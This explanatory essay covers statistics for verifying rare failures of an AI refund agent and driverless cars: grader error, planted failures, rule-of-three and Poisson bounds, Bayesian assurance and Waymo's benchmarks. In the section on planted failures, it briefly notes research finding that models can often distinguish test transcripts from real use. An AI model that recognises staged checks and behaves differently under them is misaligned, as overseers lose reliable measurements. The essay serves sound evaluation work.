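The grader is more useful for deciding which tasks people should read. In two-stage checking, employees review every flagged task and a random sample of the unflagged ones. Reviewing 1,010 flagged tasks a month at two minutes each takes about 34 hours and should find 9 or 10 real failures. The shop no longer needs to know the grader's specificity, because employees discard the false flags.

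The remaining uncertainty is about failures that the grader missed. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) explains that misses are harder to measure than false flags, because false flags are in a small group while misses are a small part of a very large one. If employees check 3,000 random unflagged tasks and find no failure, the failure rate among unflagged tasks could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as about 0.1%, or 1,000 missed failures per million. The shop has confirmed about 10 severe failures, but from this evidence alone it can't rule out having missed a hundred times as many. To show with the same confidence that misses are at most 10 per million, it would have to check about 300,000 unflagged tasks without finding a failure.

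*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) reports such an audit of the answer key for a test in which AI systems turn questions into database queries. Experts reviewed all 73 answers that an earlier check had flagged and found 40 defective. They also sampled 40 answers that had been checked but not flagged, of which 8 were defective, and 40 that had never been checked, of which 3 were defective. The resulting estimate was that 12.2% to 22.8% of the whole answer key was defective. Three quarters of the estimate's variance came from the unchecked answers, even though they had the lowest defect rate.

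The shop can do better by sampling more heavily where failures are likely. Suppose it suspects that failures are concentrated in the 50,000 orders a month that customers pay for in a foreign currency. If 3,000 random unflagged orders from this group contain no failures, the shop can conclude with the same confidence that the group contains at most about 50 missed failures. It still needs a separate sample of the other 950,000 tasks in case its suspicion is wrong.

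Pinterest applies this idea continuously. It samples items with higher risk scores more often, then weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection so that the extra sampling doesn't bias the estimate. Every item has some chance of selection, even if it has no score. At the same labelling budget, this method raised the share of rule-breaking items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderate use of the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but relying on it too heavily made the interval almost three times as wide as moderate use did, because a few low-score items then had very large weights.

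Tasks can also be grouped for sampling by the grader's confidence. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the resulting estimate is valid because people check a random sample within each group and weight the groups by size. An inaccurate confidence score makes the groups less useful but doesn't bias the estimate.

### Planting failures to measure sensitivity

The shop needs known failures to measure how many the grader catches. At 10 severe failures a month, it would take 20 months to collect 200 real ones, even if the shop found them all. It can instead create 200 faulty cases, such as a transcript in which the agent charges a card instead of crediting it, and mix them with the ordinary tasks the grader sees. If the grader flags 190, its measured sensitivity is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 97%. The shop must mark these cases in its log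 so that they don't enter the failure count, and ensure that they trigger no payments.

Planted failures may be easier to catch than real ones, because they include only mistakes that someone has thought of and tend to be clear. Real failures include some that went unnoticed because they looked right. Li and colleagues found that models can often tell test transcripts from real use, so a model may also recognise a staged case.

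The resulting error can be large. In the earlier example, half the failures involved customers who share a name, and reviewers caught only 10% of those. If the grader also catches 10% of those and 95% of the others, its real sensitivity is 52.5%, so it flags about 5 of the 10 failures. But if none of the planted cases involves a shared name, the shop will estimate the grader's sensitivity at 95% and conclude that it has found nearly all the failures.

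Dobi and colleagues warn that if the grader makes more mistakes on high-risk content, its error rates on a validation set assembled for convenience will differ from its error rates on the content people actually see. Pinterest therefore also sends a random part of each daily sample to human reviewers.

The shop can make planted cases more realistic by copying the details of past failures. It can also test the grader on real failures that customers and banks reported. If they reported 40 severe failures over the past year, the shop can look up how many the grader flagged at the time. This test leaves out failures that neither the grader nor the customers noticed.

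### Prediction-powered inference

For common failures, the shop can combine the grader's million labels with a few thousand human ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the average of the machine labels and subtract the average mistake, which they measure on the tasks that people have also labelled:

estimate = average machine label on all tasks − average of (machine label − human label) on the checked tasks

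Suppose the shop wants to know how often the agent explains the refund policy incorrectly to customers. The grader flags 11.7% of all tasks. Employees check 2,000 random tasks, of which the grader flagged 230. They find that 54 of those flags are false and that the grader missed 20 failures, so the sample contains 196 real failures. In this sample, the grader overstates the failure rate by (230 − 196) / 2,000, or 1.7 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for all tasks is 11.7% − 1.7% = 10.0%.

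The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the machine labels / N) on either side of the estimate, where n is the number of checked tasks and N the number of graded ones. Here it is 0.84 percentage points. The 2,000 human labels alone would give 9.8%, plus or minus 1.3 points. To match the combined estimate's precision without a grader, employees would have to check about 4,800 tasks. The method makes no assumption about the grader's accuracy, but the basic version requires the checked tasks to come from the same population as the rest.

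*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if a grader is no more accurate than the system it grades, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The paper found even smaller savings in practice. The refund example saves more because its grader agrees with people on 96.3% of tasks, while the agent is right on only 90%. A shop that used the same model as agent and grader probably couldn't count on the grader being more accurate than the agent.

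The method barely helps with severe failures. A refined version, PPI++, adjusts the weight given to the machine labels. With 10 failures per million and the grader described earlier, the best weight is about 0.01, and the variance is less than 1% lower than with human labels alone. The shop gains far more by having people read the flagged tasks.

Even for common failures, careful sampling may capture most of the benefit. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared methods on three sets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems. They divided the outputs into ten groups by the grader's score and had people label a random sample from each, in proportion to its size. In the main tests, adding the best fixed correction to this design reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%. A more elaborate method used early labels to decide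 where to collect the rest. It improved the estimates for most of the question-answering systems, but its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with the simple design.

Software for these methods is becoming available. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes GLIDE, a library that calculates the estimates and chooses which items people should label. One option uses the prices of a grader call and an expert label to minimise the error for a given budget.

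### Comparing versions and reporting the results

According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat the grader's output as correct or apply rough fixes, such as combining the results of several prompts.

Corrected results can also mislead, especially when a team compares two systems. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had model graders mark answers from two small language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw results from one of the graders put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the results with the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. PPI++, using human labels specific to each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about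 three times its true lead.

The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures a grader's quality by J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. J is 0 for a grader that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The correction formula divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mistake in the error rates.

The refund shop faces the same risk when it changes versions. Suppose a new version explains its decisions more fluently, so the grader misses more of its failures. If the shop reuses the grader's error rates from the old version, it will mistake the extra missed failures for an improvement in the system.

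Lee and colleagues defend reusing a grader's error rates when the failure rate changes but the grader remains equally good at recognising failures and correct outputs. Under that condition, the Rogan–Gladen formula stays unbiased, while standard prediction-powered inference with old labels does not. Fiedler's results suggest that the condition may not hold when the system itself changes. A team that can afford human labels for a new random sample from each version doesn't need to rely on this condition.

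Fiedler recommends that anyone who publishes results from a model grader state whether and how they corrected those results, how many human labels they used, and whether the compared systems shared those labels. They should also report confidence intervals, the sources of randomness these cover, the grader's sensitivity, specificity and J, and the difference in J between the compared systems. If J is low or differs clearly between systems, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing the method that gives the most favourable result.

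Switching the model used as a grader could change the measured failure rate even if the agent hasn't changed. Dobi and colleagues found that sensitivity differed by more than ten percentage points between individual grader models. Pinterest keeps its grader's model version fixed where it can, and tests every update against expert labels before using it.

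## What a small number of failures can prove

Suppose employees audit a random sample of the refund agent's tasks and find no severe failures. The estimated rate of severe failures is then zero, but the agent may still fail severely on occasion. The audit does establish an upper bound, which is the highest severe failure rate compatible with the data at a stated confidence level.

The chance of n independent tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n, as before. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

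(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

upper bound ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if an audit of n tasks finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Finding no severe failures in 200 tasks therefore supports a bound of only 1.5%. To show that the agent meets its target of at most 10 severe failures per million tasks, the shop needs 3/0.00001, or about 300,000 audited tasks without a severe failure.

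The 95% means that an agent that fails on 10 or more tasks per million would pass this audit at most 5% of the time. The probability that a passing agent meets its target is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how likely the agent was to meet the target before the test. Other confidence levels change only the numerator of the fraction, to 0.69 for 50%, 2.3 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. The audit would therefore need about 69,000 tasks at 50% confidence and 461,000 at 99%.

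The agent handles 300,000 tasks in about nine days, but checking them at two minutes each would take employees 10,000 hours. They would also have to recognise every severe failure they saw. If they recognised only 90%, they would have to check about 333,000 tasks to support the same bound.

### When the audit finds a failure

One severe failure doesn't prove that the agent misses its target, but it does raise the upper bound. When failures are rare and independent, their number follows the Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected count m (the failure rate multiplied by the number of tasks). After k failures, the 95% upper limit on m is the value at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

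e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^k/k!) = 0.05

With k = 0, this is the rule of three again. With k = 1, the equation is e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05, which gives m = 4.74. Dividing m by the target rate gives the number of tasks the shop must audit.

| Severe failures found | Upper limit on the expected count | Audited tasks needed to show at most 10 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 474,000 |
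| 2 | 6.30 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 775,000 |
| 5 | 10.51 | 1,051,000 |
| 10 | 16.96 | 1,696,000 |

For any other count k, the limit is half the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with 2k + 2 degrees of freedom, which a spreadsheet can calculate.

A two-sided 95% interval also has a lower limit and leaves 2.5% in each tail. If employees find three severe failures in 300,000 tasks, the estimate is 10 per million, and the exact interval runs from 2.1 to 29 per million. The usual shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard deviations would put the lower limit below zero. It is safe only for larger counts, and Kalra and Paddock (2016) use it in *Driving to Safety* when they expect more than 30 failures.

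A test that allows no failures also often rejects agents that meet the target. An agent that fails severely on 5 tasks per million has half the failure rate the target allows, but only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 tasks without a severe failure. To pass nine times out of ten, an agent would need a rate of about 0.35 per million. If the test instead had 1.7 million tasks and allowed ten failures, an agent at the limit would be no more likely to pass, but the agent with 5 per million would pass about three times in four.

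The shop should choose its test before the audit starts. Suppose it plans to check 300,000 tasks, finds one failure, and extends the audit to 474,000 tasks, hoping to find no more. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, which raises its total chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

If the shop changes the agent to correct the failure, the result is a new version, and the old count no longer applies directly to it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the increase in risk from a bad repair has no upper limit. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure.

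### How far a driverless car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock applied the same statistics to driverless cars. In 2013 American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile is one trial, the number of miles a fleet must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no worse is:

n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about 12.5 years to drive the required distance. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same formula gives a requirement of only about 3.9 million miles without an injury.

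Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the fleet would have to drive to estimate its fatality rate to within 20%. A Poisson count of x failures has a standard deviation of about √x. The 95% interval therefore extends 1.96 × √x on either side, which is 1.96/√x as a share of the count. Setting this share to 0.2 gives:

x = (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths

At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 96 deaths correspond to about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same fleet. A safer car would need to drive farther because deaths would be rarer, and at half the human rate the distance would double.

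To estimate a rate of 10 severe failures per million to within 20%, the shop would have to audit about 9.6 million of the refund agent's tasks, which is all the work the agent does in almost ten months. The shop doesn't need this precision if it only wants to know whether the rate is below a limit.

The figures in years depend on the size of the fleet. Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles by 2020, and its total has since grown more than tenfold. But the formula assumes a single failure rate throughout, and a company that updates its cars while the miles add up is testing a series of versions whose failure rates may differ.

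### Why testing alone cannot show ultra-high reliability

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft and nuclear plants long before driverless cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) call a system ultrareliable if it fails less than once in 10 million hours. They consider software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

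They also examined whether developers could save time by extrapolating. A reliability growth model fits a trend to the failure rates of successive versions as developers remove faults, then predicts the rate of the latest version. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

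Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs infrequently in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day in use and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure drops to 1.3 years. They doubted that this would help much in practice, since slow systems usually take longer to process each input and someone still has to decide whether each answer is correct. The refund agent has the second problem, because the shop could run it on simulated requests at any speed, but checking the results would take as long as before.

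Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from a Bayesian calculation, in which the observer assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates. If an observer with no prior knowledge sees a system work for a time t₀ without failure, the probability that it works for a further time t is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To show that a system has an even chance of running for a billion hours without a failure, an observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without one. By the same formula, after 300,000 tasks without a failure, the refund agent has only an even chance of completing another 300,000 without one.

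A good record with earlier products is only limited evidence that a new system is ultra-reliable. If a development method has succeeded on all n previous projects, and the observer had no opinion about it beforehand, the probability of success on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%, which is encouraging but well short of near-certainty.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still thought the basic message of their earlier work was valid. Readers had taken them to mean that nobody could prove a failure probability below a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. They had set no such limit, because what an engineer can show depends on the system and the available evidence. Faster computers had also made very long simulated tests feasible, which shifted the doubt to whether the test equipment works properly and whether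 the program that judges the outputs can be trusted.

The refund agent's target is about 0.014 severe failures an hour, which is far outside the ultra-reliable range, so the shop could show by testing alone that the agent meets it, if it paid for the audit. For rarer failures, deliberately searching for them can reduce the amount of testing needed, and evidence from outside the test can also help.

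### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian inference combines that knowledge with the test results. An assessor starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate, and updates it as results arrive. The choice of prior hardly matters after many failures, but it can determine the conclusion after none or one. Few assessors can justify a complete prior, and one who picks a curve for mathematical convenience adds assumptions that no evidence supports.

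Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, introduced a method that needs much less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended it to driverless cars. It has three steps:

1. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. In one example, a company aims for a fatality rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and before any road test the assessor is 90% confident that the car achieves this. The assessor says nothing about how the other 10% is spread over higher rates.
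2. Among all the priors that fit this statement, the assessor finds the one least favourable to the claim, which is that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. For a test without failures, this prior puts the whole 90% exactly at the company's goal, the worst rate the belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate. A car there breaks the claim by the smallest margin, so it has the best chance of passing the test anyway.
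3. The assessor updates this prior with the test results by Bayes' rule.

Let b be the prior belief, g the company's goal and p the rate in the claim. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least:

b(1 − g)^n / [b(1 − g)^n + (1 − b)(1 − p)^n]

A car whose death rate matched the goal would have a 99.3% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and a car just above the human rate would have a 47% chance. Multiplying these chances by the prior beliefs gives 0.9 × 0.993 = 0.893 and 0.1 × 0.47 = 0.047. After 69 million miles without a death, the confidence that the car meets the goal is therefore 0.893 / (0.893 + 0.047), or 95%.

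The assessor therefore needs 69 million miles instead of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. With a prior belief of 10%, the requirement rises to 476 million, so the method can also lengthen the test. Kalra and Paddock's 95% figure limits how often an unsafe car would pass, while the Bayesian 95% is the probability that the claim is true, given the prior belief.

The refund shop could use the same formula. If it started out 90% confident that the agent makes at most 1 severe failure per million tasks, about 83,000 tasks without a severe failure would make it 95% confident that the agent meets the limit of 10 per million. If it started out less than about 56% confident, it would need more than the 300,000 tasks that the ordinary test requires.

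An obvious objection is that the conclusion comes mostly from the prior belief. The assessor was already 90% confident before the car had driven a mile, and 69 million miles raised this to 95%. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that anyone who wants assurance of very high reliability must start with very strong beliefs, and that such beliefs need a scientific foundation.

Zhao and colleagues reply that the belief can rest on evidence. A car may have a simple safety system, separate from its learned software, that brings it to a stop. Engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods, and the assessor can then look up how many similarly verified systems proved free of serious faults in long use. The method also states the belief explicitly and adds no favourable assumptions to it. For instance, no amount of driving without a death can support a claim stricter than the company's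 goal, because the assessor stated no belief about lower rates.

This answers the charge of hidden assumptions but doesn't explain where a 90% belief should come from. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, calls justifying sufficiently strong prior beliefs an unsolved problem. The refund shop can partly justify such a belief if a few lines of verified code block every charge to a customer's card. That code supports a strong belief that the system won't make wrong charges, but not that it won't leak bank details.

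A single failure can cancel the advantage of a prior belief in the car's safety. To claim a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the exact Poisson limit requires about 1.15 billion miles. The conservative method, with the same 90% prior belief that the car meets its goal, requires 3.88 billion. Cars that meet the goal include one so safe that a death would be almost impossible. After a death, the least favourable prior puts the 90% on such a car, so the death counts heavily against the belief that the goal is met.

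The method can also carry evidence over to a new version. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 99% confident that version B is no worse. Version B then needs about 19 million miles of its own to support the same claim. If the assessor is only 80% confident, version B needs about 170 million miles, more than version A needed from scratch. This is because the assessor had a direct reason to think version A met the goal, but for version B has only the comparison with A.

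### When failures come in clusters

All these calculations assume that failures are independent. Suppose each customer brings the refund agent 10 tasks in a session. If the agent confuses the customer with someone else on the first task, it may repeat the mistake on the rest. If the correlation between tasks in a session is 0.2, then after one severe failure, each of the other tasks has about a 20% chance of failing severely too, instead of 1 in 100,000.

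Let v be the variance of a single task's outcome. For m independent tasks, the variance of the failure count is m × v. A correlation of ρ between every two tasks adds m(m − 1) × ρ × v, so the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of tasks by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tasks that would carry the same information:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] = 300,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 107,000

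If employees audit 30,000 whole sessions and find no severe failure, the rule of three now gives an upper bound of about 28 severe failures per million tasks instead of 10. To lower the bound to 10, they would have to audit 840,000 tasks without finding a severe failure.

Because the formula compares variances, it is only a guide when there are no failures. The exact bound depends on how failures cluster. Under one common model, the beta-binomial, it would be about 19 per million. Employees can avoid the loss by checking one random task from each of 300,000 sessions, but the agent handles only 100,000 sessions a month, so they would have to keep the same version of it for three months. Clustering also makes monthly failure counts vary more than they would if failures were independent, which statisticians call overdispersion.

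The shop may not know whether its tasks are correlated. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to account for this uncertainty. Its model has two unknowns, the probability x that a run of the software fails and the probability λ that a run fails if the previous one failed. The correlation between successive runs is (λ − x)/(1 − x), which is zero when λ equals x.

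In this model, a very long series of successes can eventually reduce confidence. Software with even a tiny failure rate becomes less and less likely to get through the whole series as it grows. Tests that were all alike and easy, or a checker that overlooked failures, may then explain the successes better, since neither explanation becomes less likely as the successes mount up.

Salako and Zhao give an example in which software passes all 100,000 tests and the developers' goal is a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.000047. If the assessor instead starts with a 0.35% belief that the tests are positively correlated, the bound is 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. This is because software that just meets the goal has only a 37% chance of passing every test if the tests are independent, but would almost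 certainly pass if they were perfectly correlated. Passing every test therefore raises the assessor's belief in correlation to just over 1%, which is more than the 1% chance of error that a 99% bound allows.

This is a worst case and doesn't mean that clean tests are usually worthless. If the software might be completely free of faults, the confidence never falls in this way. A few failures can also help, because perfectly correlated tests would all fail or all succeed, so a mix of results rules out perfect correlation. After an isolated failure, enough further successes can bring the confidence close to certainty. The refund shop can gather evidence against the unfavourable explanations by drawing tasks at random from real use and planting known failures to test the auditors.

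### What the tests and the log must contain

A bound applies only to the conditions the sample represents. Salako and Zhao require each kind of test case to appear with the same probability as in real operation. If the shop audited only orders in dollars, 300,000 clean tasks would provide no evidence about orders in foreign currencies.

Even a representative sample measures small groups less precisely than the whole. A random sample of 300,000 tasks contains about 15,000 foreign-currency orders. If none of these orders fails severely, the upper bound on the group's severe failure rate is 3/15,000, or 200 per million. This is the same as the group's rate in the earlier example, where all the severe failures were in foreign-currency orders.

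The detail recorded about each failure matters too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies logs that record when a failure happened but not its type. Its example is a safety monitor in a driverless car, which can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by not intervening when there is danger. As long as there are no failures, the missing detail doesn't change the number of failure-free decisions the assessor needs.

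Knowing the type of failure can make a very large difference after a single failure. In one case, the monitor had made about 900 billion correct decisions before it failed. An assessor who knew the type of failure needed about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly 1,000 times as many as an assessor who knew only that something had failed. If the prior beliefs of the assessor who knew the type allowed that a good monitor might never make one of the two kinds of mistake, no number of further correct decisions was enough, because a single mistake of that kind ruled out the favourable explanation.

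The assessor with the less detailed log thus reached the more optimistic conclusion, even though both assessors used a conservative method. These numbers come from worst-case priors and illustrative targets, so the refund shop shouldn't expect the same ratio. But it can easily guard against this optimism by recording wrong charges and leaked bank details as separate types of failure. If an old log gives only the total, the shop can stay conservative by repeating the calculation for every possible split between the types and using the lowest confidence, as Salako and Muhammad show.

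## Counting exposure and comparing with a benchmark

Failure counts without exposure can mislead about how one system has changed over time, just as they can put two driverless-car companies in the wrong order. Suppose the refund agent's failures rise by 50%, from 1,000 in March to 1,500 in June. If its workload doubles over the same period, from 1 million tasks to 2 million, its failure rate falls from 0.1% to 0.075%.

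The choice of unit can also change the conclusion. Suppose a new version of the agent makes 20 tool calls per task instead of 10 and still fails on 0.1% of tasks. Its failures per tool call have halved, but customers get as many wrong refunds as before. The shop should count tasks if it cares about harm to customers. Counting tool calls is more useful to an engineer who wants to know how reliable each step is.

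The count and the exposure must also use the same unit, so a rate based on the miles each vehicle drives should count crashed vehicles, not crashes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, gives an example in which two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There are 0.5 crashes per 100 miles driven, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A taxi company knows only its own cars' miles, so it measures one crash per 100 miles. If it compared that with a human benchmark of 0.5, its cars would look twice as dangerous as human drivers who crash equally often. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

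Waymo also prefers crashes per mile to miles per crash, because equal increases in miles per crash can reflect different reductions in the crash rate. An increase from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash cuts the crash rate by 50%, while an increase from 750,000 to 1 million cuts it by 25%.

### Incident databases without exposure

The AI Incident Database collects public reports, mostly from the news, of harm involving AI. It doesn't record how much people use the systems, so a rising count may mean more danger, more use or more press coverage.

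*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 driverless-car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. The monthly count was nearly flat, with a slope of +0.006 incidents per month (p = 0.775). For the four years from December 2020, the paper also adjusted for exposure, using the miles that companies reported to California. Over that period, the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month (p = 0.274). A p-value is the probability of seeing a trend at least this strong if there were really none, and both values are too high for the trends to be statistically significant.

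Abraham and colleagues interpret the difference in direction as a sign that growing use, rather than growing danger, explains the number of incidents. They may be right, but the rate is based on only 39 incidents, and it divides incidents from several jurisdictions by miles driven in California alone. A crash in Phoenix would therefore raise the rate, even though miles driven in Phoenix are not counted.

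The mileage also seems to leave out much of the driving in California. The highest monthly total for all companies combined was 1.05 million miles, in August 2023. But *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) includes Waymo figures showing that the company's cars drove 18.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, an average of more than 1.5 million a month. The gap probably exists because the state's mileage reports come from companies testing their cars. If so, the calculated rates for 2024 are too high, and the real decline may have been steeper.

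News reports are a poor guide even to the number of crashes. The database's monthly incident count had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of collisions that companies must report to California. In October 2023 Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, suspended its driverless service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Press coverage then raised the database's incident count, while the number of collisions Cruise reported to California fell almost to zero.

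No exposure figure exists for many AI systems. Abraham and colleagues also studied deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). As a stand-in for use, they counted the stars (a kind of bookmark) that people gave to eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site for sharing software. After adjusting for stars and media attention, they dated the rise in incidents to March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. That date is tentative because stars measure interest in a program, not the number of fakes people make with it.

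### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo publishes data on its cars' crashes and the miles they drive. By June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. On its safety page, Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Such a comparison needs a benchmark rate, which is the failure rate of a comparison group for the same kind of use.

The refund shop would need a benchmark adjusted for the mix of orders to compare its agent with its employees. Suppose employees fail on 0.2% of dollar orders and 1% of foreign-currency orders, and handle equal numbers of each. Their average is 0.6%, so an agent that fails on 0.3% of its orders appears twice as good. But only 5% of the agent's orders are in foreign currencies. Employees with that mix would fail on 0.24% of orders (0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 1%), so the agent is worse than the employees.

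Waymo makes the same kind of adjustment in several steps:

- **Place:** it takes police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense areas tend to have more crashes.
- **Roads and vehicles:** it includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.
- **Crash definition:** it compares crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag deployed, and crashes with a serious injury or death. An injury to anyone counts, inside or outside the Waymo car and whoever was at fault.
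- **Unreported crashes:** federal rules require Waymo to report every crash with an alleged injury, but the US road safety regulator estimates that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes never reach the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. It doesn't correct the other two rates.

If police record 68% of injury crashes, the true human rate is the recorded rate divided by 0.68, or 47% higher. Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark with this correction and about 74% fewer without it. Waymo acknowledges that the national estimate may be wrong for particular cities.

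| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's cars crash slightly more often per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but their reduction relative to the human benchmark is larger in San Francisco because the benchmark there is more than three times as high. The overall reduction therefore depends on where the company drives. It would be about 68% if only Phoenix and Los Angeles were counted.

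The reduction also varies by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 the benchmark predicts. Its 88 rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below the benchmark and make up almost half of its injury crashes.

### The record from 56.7 to 271 million miles

Waymo updates the comparison every few months. In the table below, the figure at 56.7 million miles comes from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* and the one at 96 million from EVMagz. The rest come from Waymo's announcements in March and June 2026 and from the current safety page.

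| Driverless miles | Data through | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56.7 million | Early 2025 | – | 85% |
| 96 million | June 2025 | – | 91% |
| More than 170 million | December 2025 | 82% | 92% |
| More than 220 million | March 2026 | 82% | 94% |
| 271.3 million | June 2026 | 82% | 95% |

The reduction in injury crashes has been stable and is based on a large count. The latest release reports about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 expected from the benchmark. Serious-injury crashes, which include fatal ones, are much rarer. In the release covering more than 220 million miles, Waymo reported 47 fewer than the benchmark, a 94% reduction. This implies 50 expected crashes (47 / 0.94) and 3 actual ones.

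For a count of 3, the exact 95% Poisson interval is 0.62 to 8.77. Dividing both ends by the 50 expected crashes gives 1.2% and 17.5% of the human rate, so the reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%. This calculation ignores random error in the human rate, which is reasonable because the human data cover billions of miles. It also leaves out any error in how Waymo built the benchmark.

The latest release gives 55 fewer crashes and a reduction of 94.8%, which implies 58 expected and again 3 observed. Waymo's city figures give the same count. The benchmark predicts about 9.5 serious crashes in Phoenix and about 32.5 in San Francisco, so reductions of 89.5% and 93.9% leave one crash and two crashes respectively. The other three areas had none. The interval for the overall reduction is now about 85% to 99%.

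The 92% in the release at 170 million miles also fits three serious crashes. Waymo then added about 100 million miles without counting another. A fleet that kept having three per 170 million miles would have about a 17% chance of driving that far without one, so the rise from 92% to 95% doesn't show that the cars improved.

Some recent serious crashes may also be missing from the count. Waymo classifies a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and marks the case as unknown if the report hasn't arrived by publication. If two such cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 91%, with an interval of roughly 80% to 97%.

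### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately. It says it hasn't yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

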